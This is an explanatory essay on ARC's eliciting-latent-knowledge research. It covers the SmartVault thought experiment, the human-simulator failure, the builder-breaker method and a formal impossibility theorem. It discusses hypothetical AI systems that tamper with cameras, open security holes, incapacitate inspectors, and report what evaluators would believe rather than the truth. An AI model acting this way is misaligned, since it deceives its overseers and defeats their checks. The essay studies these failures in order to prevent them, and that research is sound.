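# Why the eliciting-latent-knowledge program declined to assume readable representations

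## Background: asking a prediction model what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about things its human questioners cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, posed the problem under that name in December 2021. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing the rules they follow. Developers build a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numerical strengths of the connections between them until the network's outputs fit the training data. Developers can inspect every number in the finished network and still not know which, if any, stand for a given fact.

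In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked for a training method that would work however gradient descent had arranged the model's internals. They did not want to depend on finding where the network stores a fact and reading it off, because the fact might not have a form that people could find.

### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, as its running example. The SmartVault guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators that its owner does not know how to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a model trained to take in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecast what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge some of the forecast footage, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches through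 many action sequences and executes one whose forecast the second model rates highly. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but the hope is that anyone can look at the forecast and see whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

This procedure selects for footage of a safe diamond, whether or not the diamond is safe. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera scores as well as one that stops the thief. In Astral Codex Ten's lay retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The observer sees a diamond and gives a good rating, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves who use this trick.

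More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install them, but they had two reasons not to rely on them. Sufficiently elaborate plans might defeat any set of sensors, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in a bad position. Sending a person to check the vault has the same problem, because the person is another sensor. In the worst case they considered, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

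The researchers wanted to ask the predictor about the tampering, which it seems to "know" about. Suppose a plan will put a false picture in front of the camera and a thief will then leave with the diamond. If nothing in the predictor's computation reflected the false picture, the predictor would forecast footage of a theft. Instead, it correctly forecasts footage of the diamond in a quiet room, so its computation must reflect the tampering somewhere.

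The argument has a gap, because a predictor might have learned only an association between certain actuator commands and quiet footage, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a camera or a fake. In that case there would be little to elicit. Christiano and colleagues listed features that together would make a strong case that a model knew better than the answer it gave, but they did not define knowledge in a way that settles such cases. The question has to concern something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand, and the AI has to understand how people use the relevant words. Some feature of the model's computation also has to correlate robustly with the fact in question, and that correlation has to be part of why the model predicts well. They left the final verdict to human judgment because they thought the failures they were studying were not borderline.

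### Translating between two pictures of the world

Christiano and colleagues proposed adding a reporter to the predictor's network, a part that answers questions in ordinary language using the predictor's internal computation. Engineers call such an addition a second "head". The predictor first infers what is happening and then generates the forecast footage from that, and the reporter branches off after the first step. The predictor and reporter together should require only a little more computation than the predictor alone, since otherwise developers would have a reason to leave the reporter out.

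The reporter's task depends on how the predictor works inside, which nobody knows in general. For its analysis, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a Bayes net as a simple stand-in for the predictor. A Bayes net is a graph in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a rule for how probable each of its values is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the planned actions, computes the probability of each combination of values for the other nodes, and outputs the probabilities for the later footage. The person asking questions also has a Bayes net, with different nodes.

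In their diamond example, the person has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for every position (x, y, z), and the value of each is whatever occupies that position. Using invented numbers, suppose the vault covers the positions where x, y and z each run from 0 to 9, and the top of the pedestal is at (5, 5, 1). After working through a tampering plan, the predictor has "glass" at (5, 5, 1) and "diamond" at (40, 12, 1).

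The direct translator, the reporter ARC wanted, searches the positions for the diamond, finds it at (40, 12, 1), and checks which of the person's options covers that position. The position is outside the vault. To tell whether it is in a robber's pack, the reporter must also locate the pack from the same nodes, because the pack moves. It then sets the person's node to match and answers that the diamond is gone. The forecast footage still shows something glittering on the pedestal, so a person who had only watched it would have said that the diamond was safe. ARC considered a reporter that answers as that person would a failure, and called it the human simulator.

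An ontology is the set of basic variables in which a mind or model describes the world. The predictor's ontology here consists of positions and their contents, while the person's consists of objects and places. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identified the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the diamond example, this map is easy to write down. Christiano and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they could not specify precisely what the translating functions should do in general, or even why such functions should exist. They also expected real networks to be much messier than Bayes nets, and doubted that the mess would make honest reporting any easier.

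### Three meanings of "readable"

A representation hypothesis is a claim about how trained models store knowledge. One such hypothesis gives each familiar concept its own neuron, a single unit of the network whose output (its activation) is a number. Another gives each concept a direction in the space of all the activations, so that the concept can be read from a fixed weighted sum of many neurons' activations. Calling a model's knowledge readable assumes some hypothesis of this kind and combines three claims, any of which could be false on its own. ARC's report does not separate these claims; they are separated here for clarity. A single "diamond" neuron can illustrate the distinction.

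Suppose one neuron in the SmartVault predictor outputs 1 whenever the diamond is in the vault and 0 whenever it is gone, and later stages of the network use this output to predict the footage. Then the existence claim, that something in the model's computation tracks the fact, is true. ARC's informal test for knowledge comes close to this claim, since it checks for a feature of the computation that correlates with the fact. The feature doesn't have to be small or recognizable to a person.

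The simplicity claim is that a function that is short or needs little compute can read the tracked fact from the model's internals. The claim holds about as strongly as it could for the predictor with a diamond neuron, because the function only has to compare one number with one half. It is weaker for the predictor that stores positions, whose function takes a few lines to write but may need a lot of compute to search every position in the model's world. A third predictor might represent the diamond with so many interacting variables that the function would be long and need a lot of compute.

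The model might also have a second neuron that outputs 1 whenever a person watching the footage would believe the diamond is in the vault. The two neurons agree in every case that people can check. They disagree only when the footage has fooled people, and people label those cases wrongly or cannot label them at all. The selection claim is that we can distinguish the right readout from others that agree with it on all checkable cases. Finding a neuron that matches every label does not establish this, because the wrong neuron also matches every label. Selection also tends to get harder as the right readout gets less simple, because a search through long and elaborate functions will find many more that fit the labels without being the right readout.

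### Earlier versions of the problem

The first write-up of the translation problem that ARC knew of was de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). It considers a single agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of its current ontology, or its account of what the world consists of. If the agent later adopts a better ontology, the goal may no longer be well-defined. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent no longer has the terms in which its goal was defined. De Blanc considered defining goals over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same under any change of ontology. He rejected the idea because the programmers care about the environment, and a reward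 signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate.

His method applied to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the world between states with given probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with given probabilities. The old model is O₀, the new one is O₁, and U gives the utility of each state of O₀. If a map φ turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over states of O₀, then applying φ and then U gives a utility for each new state. De Blanc looked for a φ, along with a companion map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, that would let each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into old states, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give close to what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁, where T₀ and T₁ are the two models' tables of transition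 probabilities for that action. The models should also agree about the sensor readings. He summed the mismatches, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and had a program search for the maps that made the sum smallest.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The search got stuck in several local solutions, but the best of ten runs mapped each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old interior cells. This gave the agent the desired utility of 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere.

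This example is easier than the SmartVault because the agent can see directly when it has reached its goal, and the SmartVault's owner cannot. De Blanc also had both models written out in full as small tables, and nobody has such a table for a neural network's model of the world. He himself called the method ad hoc, limited to one class of ontologies and computationally intractable for large ones.

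Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes how training labels can teach an AI the wrong concept. Suppose people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To train it, one person places objects in front of a webcam, and a second presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The intended concept is the strawberry, but the label comes at the end of a causal chain that runs through the second person's eyes, judgment and finger. Concepts further down the chain fit the labels better. If the second person slips and labels a scarf as a strawberry, a theory of what makes someone press the button can explain the label, but a theory of strawberries can't. An AI that has learned the theory of button presses can satisfy it with a plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that presses the button.

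Yudkowsky suggested several remedies, including restricting the AI to outcomes much like its training examples and having it ask which concept people meant. He also explained that an outright ban on concepts that involve the labeller might fail, because the AI could settle on properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a hidden model of the person looking at it. This is a selection problem in the terms used above, and he left it open, though he did not think it impossible. A companion article, Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes a demonstration that would count as progress, in which an algorithm can spoof its own senses but still pursues only the real object.

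Both difficulties remain even when people know exactly what they want. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* notes that we might know precisely what diamonds are and still not know how to find them inside an agent's model of its environment.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asked what human goals refer to. He modelled a person as an agent with an internal network of causes and effects. Most variables in this network are latent, meaning that the agent infers them and never observes them directly. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are not raw sense data, and they care more about the real state of these things than about their own estimates. An AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures may therefore misjudge what they value. If people rank worlds lower only when the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, the AI can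 conclude that they prefer genocide to go unreported.

Wentworth asked which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's head, and what "correspond" means here. Sometimes nothing corresponds. If a person wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that adopts that person's picture of the world will predict badly, and an AI that does not adopt it may have no variable for the goal to refer to. Wentworth was more hopeful about trees, because the pattern recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien with a radically different model could recognize it. That is some reason to expect a capable predictor to track trees, or diamonds, in some way, but it does not establish where in the predictor to look, and Wentworth offered no procedure for finding out.

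### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues regarded the pointers problem as essentially the same as their own central difficulty, and gave much of the credit for recognizing it to earlier researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But they assumed less about the predictor, whose workings might not resemble what people usually mean by a "world model", and required the reporter to answer only narrow questions. These are questions that already mean something to the person asking and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what had happened.

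The limit removes the problem of the ghosts and of hard cases about diamonds. A thief who takes the diamond and leaves a fake has clearly stolen it, and a reporter that denies this has failed. But if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, a reporter may answer either way. The reporter also doesn't have to teach people new concepts. If tiny machines in a man's neurons influence which number he picks when someone asks for a random one, the reporter may explain his choice as "chance". But if his brain has been hollowed out and a machine makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, a reporter that says he learned this at school is clearly wrong about why he said it.

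ARC thought there was a good chance that narrow answers would be enough for safety. It reasoned that an AI that reliably keeps people safe, and tells them the truth about whether they are safe, gives them time to work out the harder questions themselves. It also argued that if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. ARC gave more weight to a practical reason for starting with narrow answers, which is that a method that fails on easy questions isn't worth trying on hard ones.

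Even a narrow question can lack a close counterpart in the model. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world in terms of fundamental fields that change constantly, so nothing in its description stays the same from one minute to the next. Someone asks it whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The right answer is yes if the chair has simply stood there, and no if someone has replaced it with a careful copy. Any child understands the question, but working out the answer from the fields could take a very complicated function.

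## 2021: the builder-breaker method and the human simulator

Nobody knows whether a real network will ever describe chairs in terms of constantly changing fields. ARC's researchers did not need to know, because they rejected a training method if they could describe a coherent case in which it failed, even an unlikely one. Christiano (2021) had already described this approach in *My research methodology*, a blog post from before ARC's report.

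Christiano used "egregiously misaligned" for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how that changes as they get larger. He wanted one that would work regardless of these facts, partly so that it would have a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe.

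He alternated between thinking of a training algorithm and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produced an egregiously misaligned AI or could not compete with ordinary training. If he found such a story, he changed or replaced the algorithm. Otherwise, he filled in more of its details, which made it easier to find a story in which it failed.

One of Christiano's examples is essentially the SmartVault without the diamond. In his failure story, the model that predicts the camera footage comes to understand the world better than the people who rate the footage. Some plans then let the AI gain influence in ways the raters can't see and use it to hack the cameras. Hacked footage can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the search picks one of these plans. Christiano tested the story by making it more concrete. For example, the AI might change some configuration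 files in a way that opens a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

Adding detail to a story can expose a contradiction. In another of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. Christiano then changed the story so that the AI used shortcuts for some parts of the world but still worked with concepts unfamiliar to people. The revised story raised the same difficulty as the original, so he kept it.

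In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decided that a failure story was compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he treated a story as plausible until someone proved it implausible, and called this "a pretty low bar". He did not claim that his stories were likely, though he thought the camera hacking would probably happen eventually, but that it was far from certain.

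Theoretical computer scientists also look for the worst case, such as a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. They can describe that graph completely, whereas a story about the world always leaves out some details. Christiano thought this difference was real but usually one of degree, and cited the beginnings of modern cryptography. Cryptographers started with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually developed exact definitions of a secure code.

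### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues presented the same procedure as a game between a builder and a breaker. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail, which includes how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions.
3. The builder describes the reporter that they hope training will produce in that case.
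4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the test case is implausible, perhaps by asking for details until a contradiction appears, or that training would produce the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in the fifth step, the breaker has to find a new test case. Otherwise the builder has to find a new strategy, although in practice the builder often gets to revise the desired reporter first, using ideas from the bad one. The researchers hoped the game would end with a strategy that nobody could break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. It could also end with a test case that defeated every strategy they could think of and made them doubt that the problem had a solution.

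Both players can be vague as long as they could be more precise if asked. Christiano and colleagues compared this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect they could formalize it. A builder might start with a rough idea, such as labelling just the cases people are sure about. The breaker then tries to defeat every strategy based on that idea, and the builder adds details only if the breaker has difficulty doing so.

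The breaker also has to show that the bad reporter's answer is a real failure, which requires meeting three conditions. First, the model must understand the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the words. Second, the question must be narrow, and the reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign of this is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while the reporter answers that the event did not happen.

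Suppose the SmartVault's predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because a plan will replace the diamond with a convincing fake. If the predictor can also predict how people use phrases like "still in the room", a reporter that says the diamond is still in the room meets all three conditions. But if a thief also fools the predictor, the reporter's answer is only a mistake, and the breaker cannot use it.

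The researchers noted that Yudkowsky had described a related approach in 2015, the "methodology of foreseeable difficulties". They were more willing than he was to use strange counterexamples, and unlike him, they did not claim that their method was necessary for aligning powerful AI.

### Why the breaker may use a Bayes net

The breaker's first test case is a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. Real networks are far messier, but the breaker only has to describe a predictor that could exist. Christiano and colleagues argued that this one is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, and that Bayes nets are a plausible way to reason about at least some parts of the world some of the time. The builder's method has to work however gradient descent arranges the network, so it has to work for this predictor too.

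The direct translator is easy to describe in cases like the diamond example, so the builder can't object that no reporter could be honest in the test case. It would be strange if a method that worked on real networks failed on a predictor this simple. The researchers found that similar counterexamples applied to all the other simple predictors they tried, including one that makes deductions in propositional logic.

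In *My research methodology*, Christiano had answered a similar complaint that critics could make, that his stories involved networks no one would ever train. He expected capable networks to be complex, but he also expected some of their steps to resemble logical deduction or updating on evidence. He hadn't seen any alignment technique that worked *because* a model was complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to contain some part with a convenient property, such as a neuron whose behaviour people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. One readable neuron is therefore little help if the fact people need is elsewhere in the network.

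The simple case can only rule strategies out, because a strategy that works on Bayes nets might still fail on something more complicated. Christiano planned to move on to complicated cases once he could handle the simple ones.

### The first round

The builder's first strategy is to show the reporter many situations along with the right answers, using only questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it will answer harder questions honestly. The training can't cover the situations that matter most, because people don't know the right answers for them.

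To collect this data, the builder has the SmartVault operated by a weak AI whose actions people can fully understand by looking at them and the footage. The AI may tamper with the camera, but only in ways that are obvious to people. Christiano and colleagues found the strategy plausible at first, because the most natural way to answer questions might be to translate what the predictor has already inferred.

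The breaker now gives the predictor one Bayes net and the people another. When people label an example, they see the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage. They infer the values of the other nodes in their own net, then answer using the nodes the question is about.

The builder hopes for the direct translator, and the breaker offers the human simulator. The human simulator takes only the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast of the later footage from the predictor. It then infers the remaining nodes in the person's net, as a person would, and answers from those. It never uses the predictor's nodes for what is actually in the building. It therefore reports what a person *would* believe after seeing the footage, while the direct translator reports what the person *should* believe.

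The human simulator reasons from the evidence a person would have, and is right whenever that evidence is good enough. It can do this without any intent to deceive.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to catch. Suppose the weak AI produces 1,000 training videos, and people correctly label each one according to whether the diamond is in the vault at the end. The diamond is there in 800 videos and gone in the other 200, and people can tell it is gone because they see someone take it or because the tampering is crude. The direct translator and the human simulator both get all 1,000 right, so both have zero training loss, the measure of error that gradient descent is used to reduce. Holding back some of the videos as a test would not distinguish them either.

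Now a much stronger AI proposes 100 plans for protecting the diamond. For each plan, the question is whether the diamond will be in the vault at the end.

| What the plan would do | Plans | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the diamond in the vault | 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lose the diamond, and the footage shows it | 35 | No | No | No |
| Lose the diamond, and undetectable tampering hides it | 5 | No | No | Yes |

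The human simulator is right about 95 of the 100 plans. If people check its answers against the footage, they will agree with all 100. They may even think the direct translator is the faulty one, because it says "no" for five plans where the footage shows a diamond on the pedestal.

Suppose a planner discards every plan for which the reporter outputs "no" and carries out the remaining plan whose footage people rate highest out of 10. The best of the 60 honest plans gets 9.2, because stopping a real thief leaves some damage. A plan that controls what the camera shows can avoid any sign of trouble, and the best of the five tampering plans gets 9.9. With the direct translator, the planner discards all five, chooses the plan rated 9.2 and keeps the diamond, whereas with the human simulator it chooses the plan rated 9.9 and loses the diamond.

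If the planner had chosen at random from the 65 plans that the human simulator approved, it would have lost the diamond about 8% of the time (5 in 65). But it picks the plan with the best footage, so it loses the diamond every time. A reporter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety, because the planner searches for plans that score well, and a plan that the reporter wrongly approves can score very well.

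The builder could still win by arguing that gradient descent would find the direct translator anyway. Both reporters fit the labels perfectly, so the outcome depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to find some functions over others that fit the data equally well. The researchers had no argument that this bias would favour the direct translator, and said only that it was not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Under their rules, this uncertainty was enough to reject the strategy. The builder could then look for data on which the reporters disagree, or add a regularizer, a penalty meant to favour the direct translator when they agree.

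### Mistakes in the labels

The first round assumes that people never label a video wrongly. If they do, the direct translator may score worse than the human simulator. Suppose tampering fooled people in 3 of the 1,000 training videos, so they wrote "yes" when the diamond was gone. The human simulator also says "yes" in these cases, so it still has no errors according to the labels. The direct translator correctly says "no", which counts as three errors. Gradient descent would then favor the human simulator. Collecting more data doesn't help if people keep making the same kind of mistake at the same rate, because 100,000 videos would contain about 300 of these wrong labels.

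This only applies to mistakes that the reporter could predict. If someone occasionally presses the wrong button at random, the human simulator cannot predict when, so training penalizes both reporters about equally. The dangerous mistakes are the systematic ones, where the footage would lead a person to the wrong answer.

Christiano and colleagues noted that Yudkowsky seemed to regard mistaken labels, like the scarf labelled as a strawberry, as the core obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI. They disagreed that this was the main difficulty, because training could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels, so developers would need to change the training method anyway. A method that reliably produced the direct translator from perfect labels would probably also tolerate a few errors, and they thought it made sense to find out how many before worrying about the labels.

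One of the researchers' ideas for reducing the effect of errors was to stop asking the reporter to match a person's exact answer. Developers would generate an alternative to each answer, and count the original as an error only if a person thought it was unambiguously worse. The direct translator would then incur no penalty when people were merely unsure, but many poor answers would go unpenalized too. For example, if the diamond stays in the room, an answer that gave this a 10% chance may not be unambiguously worse than one that gave it a 90% chance. The researchers thought a more realistic model of the prediction process could deal with this.

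Another idea was to train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong. People could then leave a video unlabelled if the critic made them doubt their judgment. There would still have to be some videos they could label with almost no chance of error, perhaps one in a billion or whatever rate the method could tolerate. A third idea was to make the reporter learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 were enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would probably leave no errors in the training set. However, some ways of speeding up learning might themselves favour the human simulator. The researchers particularly worried about letting the reporter share parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with the predictor.

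ARC had not tested these ideas, but they make it reasonable to set label errors aside for a while. Assuming perfect labels makes the builder's task easier, and the first strategy still fails.

### A formal version from 2026

ARC's counterexample is an informal argument about two possible reporters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a theorem using causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets that have, besides the chance nodes that describe the world, decision nodes for what an agent does and utility nodes for the reward it gets. Arrows into a decision node come from the things the agent can observe when it decides.

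One of their examples is an AI that sees reports of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed and has to answer whether the sun was shining. The sunshine, Y, affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. Developers cannot base a reward on something they don't observe, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the reward.

The theorems also need a definition of a capable agent. The researchers represented the circumstances covered in training as a set of probability distributions, S. Circumstances outside training, such as reports from a hotter country or a station whose wind gauge has jammed, are shifts to new distributions. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if it gets the highest possible expected reward on each of them.

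Next, they separated truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it's correct. It is honest if it's the agent's best guess, which depends on the agent's own model of the world. Let o be everything the agent observes, and let P_A be the probabilities its model assigns. Then the answer y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′.

A football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time is being honest when he repeats the linesman's call, even when the call is wrong. But Friedl and colleagues proved that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly its truthful ones if its observations are enough to determine the right answer. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, if they could always tell which answers were correct.

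Proper scoring rules reward forecasters in a way that makes stating their real beliefs the best strategy. Using these rules requires finding out what actually happened, which developers can't do for facts that are hidden from them. Developers also want the AI to stay honest after training, when it is no longer rewarded for honest answers.

In the theorems, an evaluator E judges the agent's answers. E could be a person or some other checking procedure. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches E's best guess and 0 if it doesn't. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives E's best guess an "evaluation simulator". This term extends the idea of a human simulator to evaluators that may not be human.

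By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator E makes learnable mistakes during training, *every* agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the answer E is most likely to give differs from the answer most likely to be true. In the example of the three mislabelled videos, suppose the agent can work out that the diamond is 90% likely to be gone, but that E is 95% likely to say it is there. Saying "there" earns an expected reward of 0.95, and saying "gone" earns 0.05, so a robustly capable agent says "there" although it believes the diamond is gone. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its reward, provided that the best policy depends on what the world is like.

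Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result, and it concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training. It has three conditions:

- The reward depends on E's best guess, and this is always correct on the distributions in S.
- E makes mistakes on at least one distribution outside S.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S.

If all three hold, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, one that rewards true answers and one that rewards agreement with E. On every distribution in S, the same policies are optimal for both goals, so an agent that pursues agreement with E performs perfectly in training. On a distribution where E is wrong, that agent repeats E's mistake. In the SmartVault example, S is the 1,000 videos, and the five tampering plans fall outside it.

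The proof relies mostly on the third condition. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. Given indifference, they only have to show that the evaluation simulator is one of the agents that perform perfectly in training. The theorem makes ARC's argument precise, but it gives no new reason to expect training to go wrong and no probability that it will. Even if gradient descent always produced honest agents in practice, a strategy would still count as indifferent if its developers had no grounds for expecting this. Under the theorem's conditions, good behaviour in training alone cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem would not apply to developers who could show that gradient descent favours honest agents.

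The theorem also does not depend on ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues set mismatch aside by assuming that the agent's model of the world has exactly the same variables as the true model, and that a question refers unambiguously to one of them. They listed this as a limitation. Under these assumptions, the agent already has a variable for exactly what people are asking about, so no one has to build diamonds out of positions or chairs out of fields. The agent can still end up reporting what the evaluator would say about that variable. Of the three claims involved in calling knowledge readable, only the one about selection fails here, and this would remain a problem even if every predictor described the world exactly as people do.

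Ontology mismatch could make things worse, because the right translation might be long and hard to find. The theorem does not cover this problem, and it applies only to questions about the values of variables, not, for example, to questions about causation.

Friedl and colleagues said their result applies to training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, which leaves open strategies that also use the network's internals. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, but only the direct translator uses the predictor's nodes for where things are. Developers who could detect this difference could reward one and penalize the other without any new labels. Friedl and colleagues suggested trying to detect it with interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals to work out what it is computing. Any such strategy needs a feature of the computation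 that reliably distinguishes the two reporters, and the theorem does not establish whether one exists.

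## 2021: why better training data led to ontology mismatch

ARC's first training strategy failed because people labelled each video using only the footage and the list of actions, which is all the human simulator uses. Christiano and colleagues next looked for better labels. If someone knew what had happened in cases where the footage would mislead a viewer, training on those cases would penalize the human simulator. They tried three ways of getting such labels. The breaker answered each of the first two with a better-informed bad reporter that still fit the labels, and the third with a case in which people might no longer be able to label the videos.

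### Labels from the person who made the plan

In the first attempt, a trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software if they tried. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and decides that the camera is working. A reporter that copies the viewer's reasoning gives the wrong answer, and training penalizes it. The direct translator does better, although it is also penalized if the operator's trick fools the predictor.

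But the operator's plan uses only ideas people already have, and the viewer could follow it if the operator explained it. The breaker therefore proposes a reporter that still reasons in the human Bayes net, but more thoroughly than any viewer, checking all hundred weaknesses. It can't reason perfectly, because some inferences take far too long. For example, if the operator encrypts a message, an observer might need exponential time to recover it.

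A reporter that does its best inference in the human net only has to match the direct translator. When the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage from a hacked camera, it must have identified the camera's weakness, and Christiano and colleagues argued that this reporter would identify it too. When the predictor misses the weakness, both reporters are wrong, so no training example favours the direct translator. The researchers admitted that this argument skips some subtleties about how hard the inferences are.

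The two reporters give different answers once a stronger AI takes over. It might use a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The human net doesn't represent this fact, so the new reporter doesn't detect the tampering.

This reporter learned to predict an operator's labels, but Christiano and colleagues argued that even an operator who used such a plan might not know what it did. A human operator who found the plan would probably have stumbled on it, and would be as surprised as the viewer. They conceded that a lucky accident isn't the most likely explanation for such a plan, but a model that had never seen anything so improbable might still generalize this way. The most likely explanation could be worse, for instance that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions.

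### Help from AI assistants

If people don't know enough about transistors, AI assistants could help them learn. ARC used "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Assistants could do much of this work faster and on a larger scale. The operator could then base plans on the new physics and label the results correctly, so a reporter that used the old human net would fail.

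The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. Several proposals, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, try to prevent this by training AIs only on tasks that people can split into smaller and smaller parts, until a person can judge each part directly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that some such method works and that the assistants honestly report what they find. They believed the strategy would still fail, because science may be a less efficient way to learn than gradient descent.

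The resources a solution uses matter because ARC required it to be competitive, so that developers would have little reason to do without it. ARC's problem statement starts from an "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would train if they didn't need it to answer questions honestly. A solution may change the network and the training procedure, but training must use only a little more computation than the benchmark needs. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the benchmark's. The finished model must also run in about the same time as the benchmark and do about as well at the original task when nobody asks it anything.

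Suppose, with invented numbers, that training the predictor takes 1,000 units of computation and developers have only 100 more available. Gradient descent discovers the fact about transistors during that training, but assisted science would need 50,000 units to reach everything the predictor knows, so the assistants stop well short. The breaker's new reporter answers as well as it can using the most accurate net that people could come to understand within the 100 units. As far as the people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. It fails when the SmartVault's AI uses knowledge missing from that net to tamper with a sensor.

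Christiano and colleagues supported this with a comparison to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They thought it very plausible that a more powerful successor would cost much less to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. If so, the best way to make predictions about biology might be to train large networks that people know little about except that they predict well.

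"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" contains no measurements of these resource requirements. It argues that gradient descent and science change a model in such different ways that there is no reason to expect them to learn the same things with the same resources. A builder could defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, with similar resources. The counterexample also depends on how many resources developers have. In the invented case, developers with 50,000 units might close the gap, although by then a competitor could have trained the less resource-intensive system many times over.

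### Adopting the best-predicting model

The third attempt uses gradient descent to improve people's own understanding. Christiano and colleagues based it on imitative generalization, a speculative proposal for searching through changes that people could make to their picture of the world. A trained model predicts how people, with AI assistants, would forecast the footage if they adopted a given change, z. The search looks for the z that makes their forecasts most accurate, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. One way to write the score is

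log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(afterᵢ | beforeᵢ, actionsᵢ, z).

Here P_H is the probability people would assign. The first term is higher when they find the change more plausible. The second term adds up, over all the training videos, how strongly they would have expected what the camera showed next. A person with assistants then uses the highest-scoring net to operate the SmartVault and label the videos.

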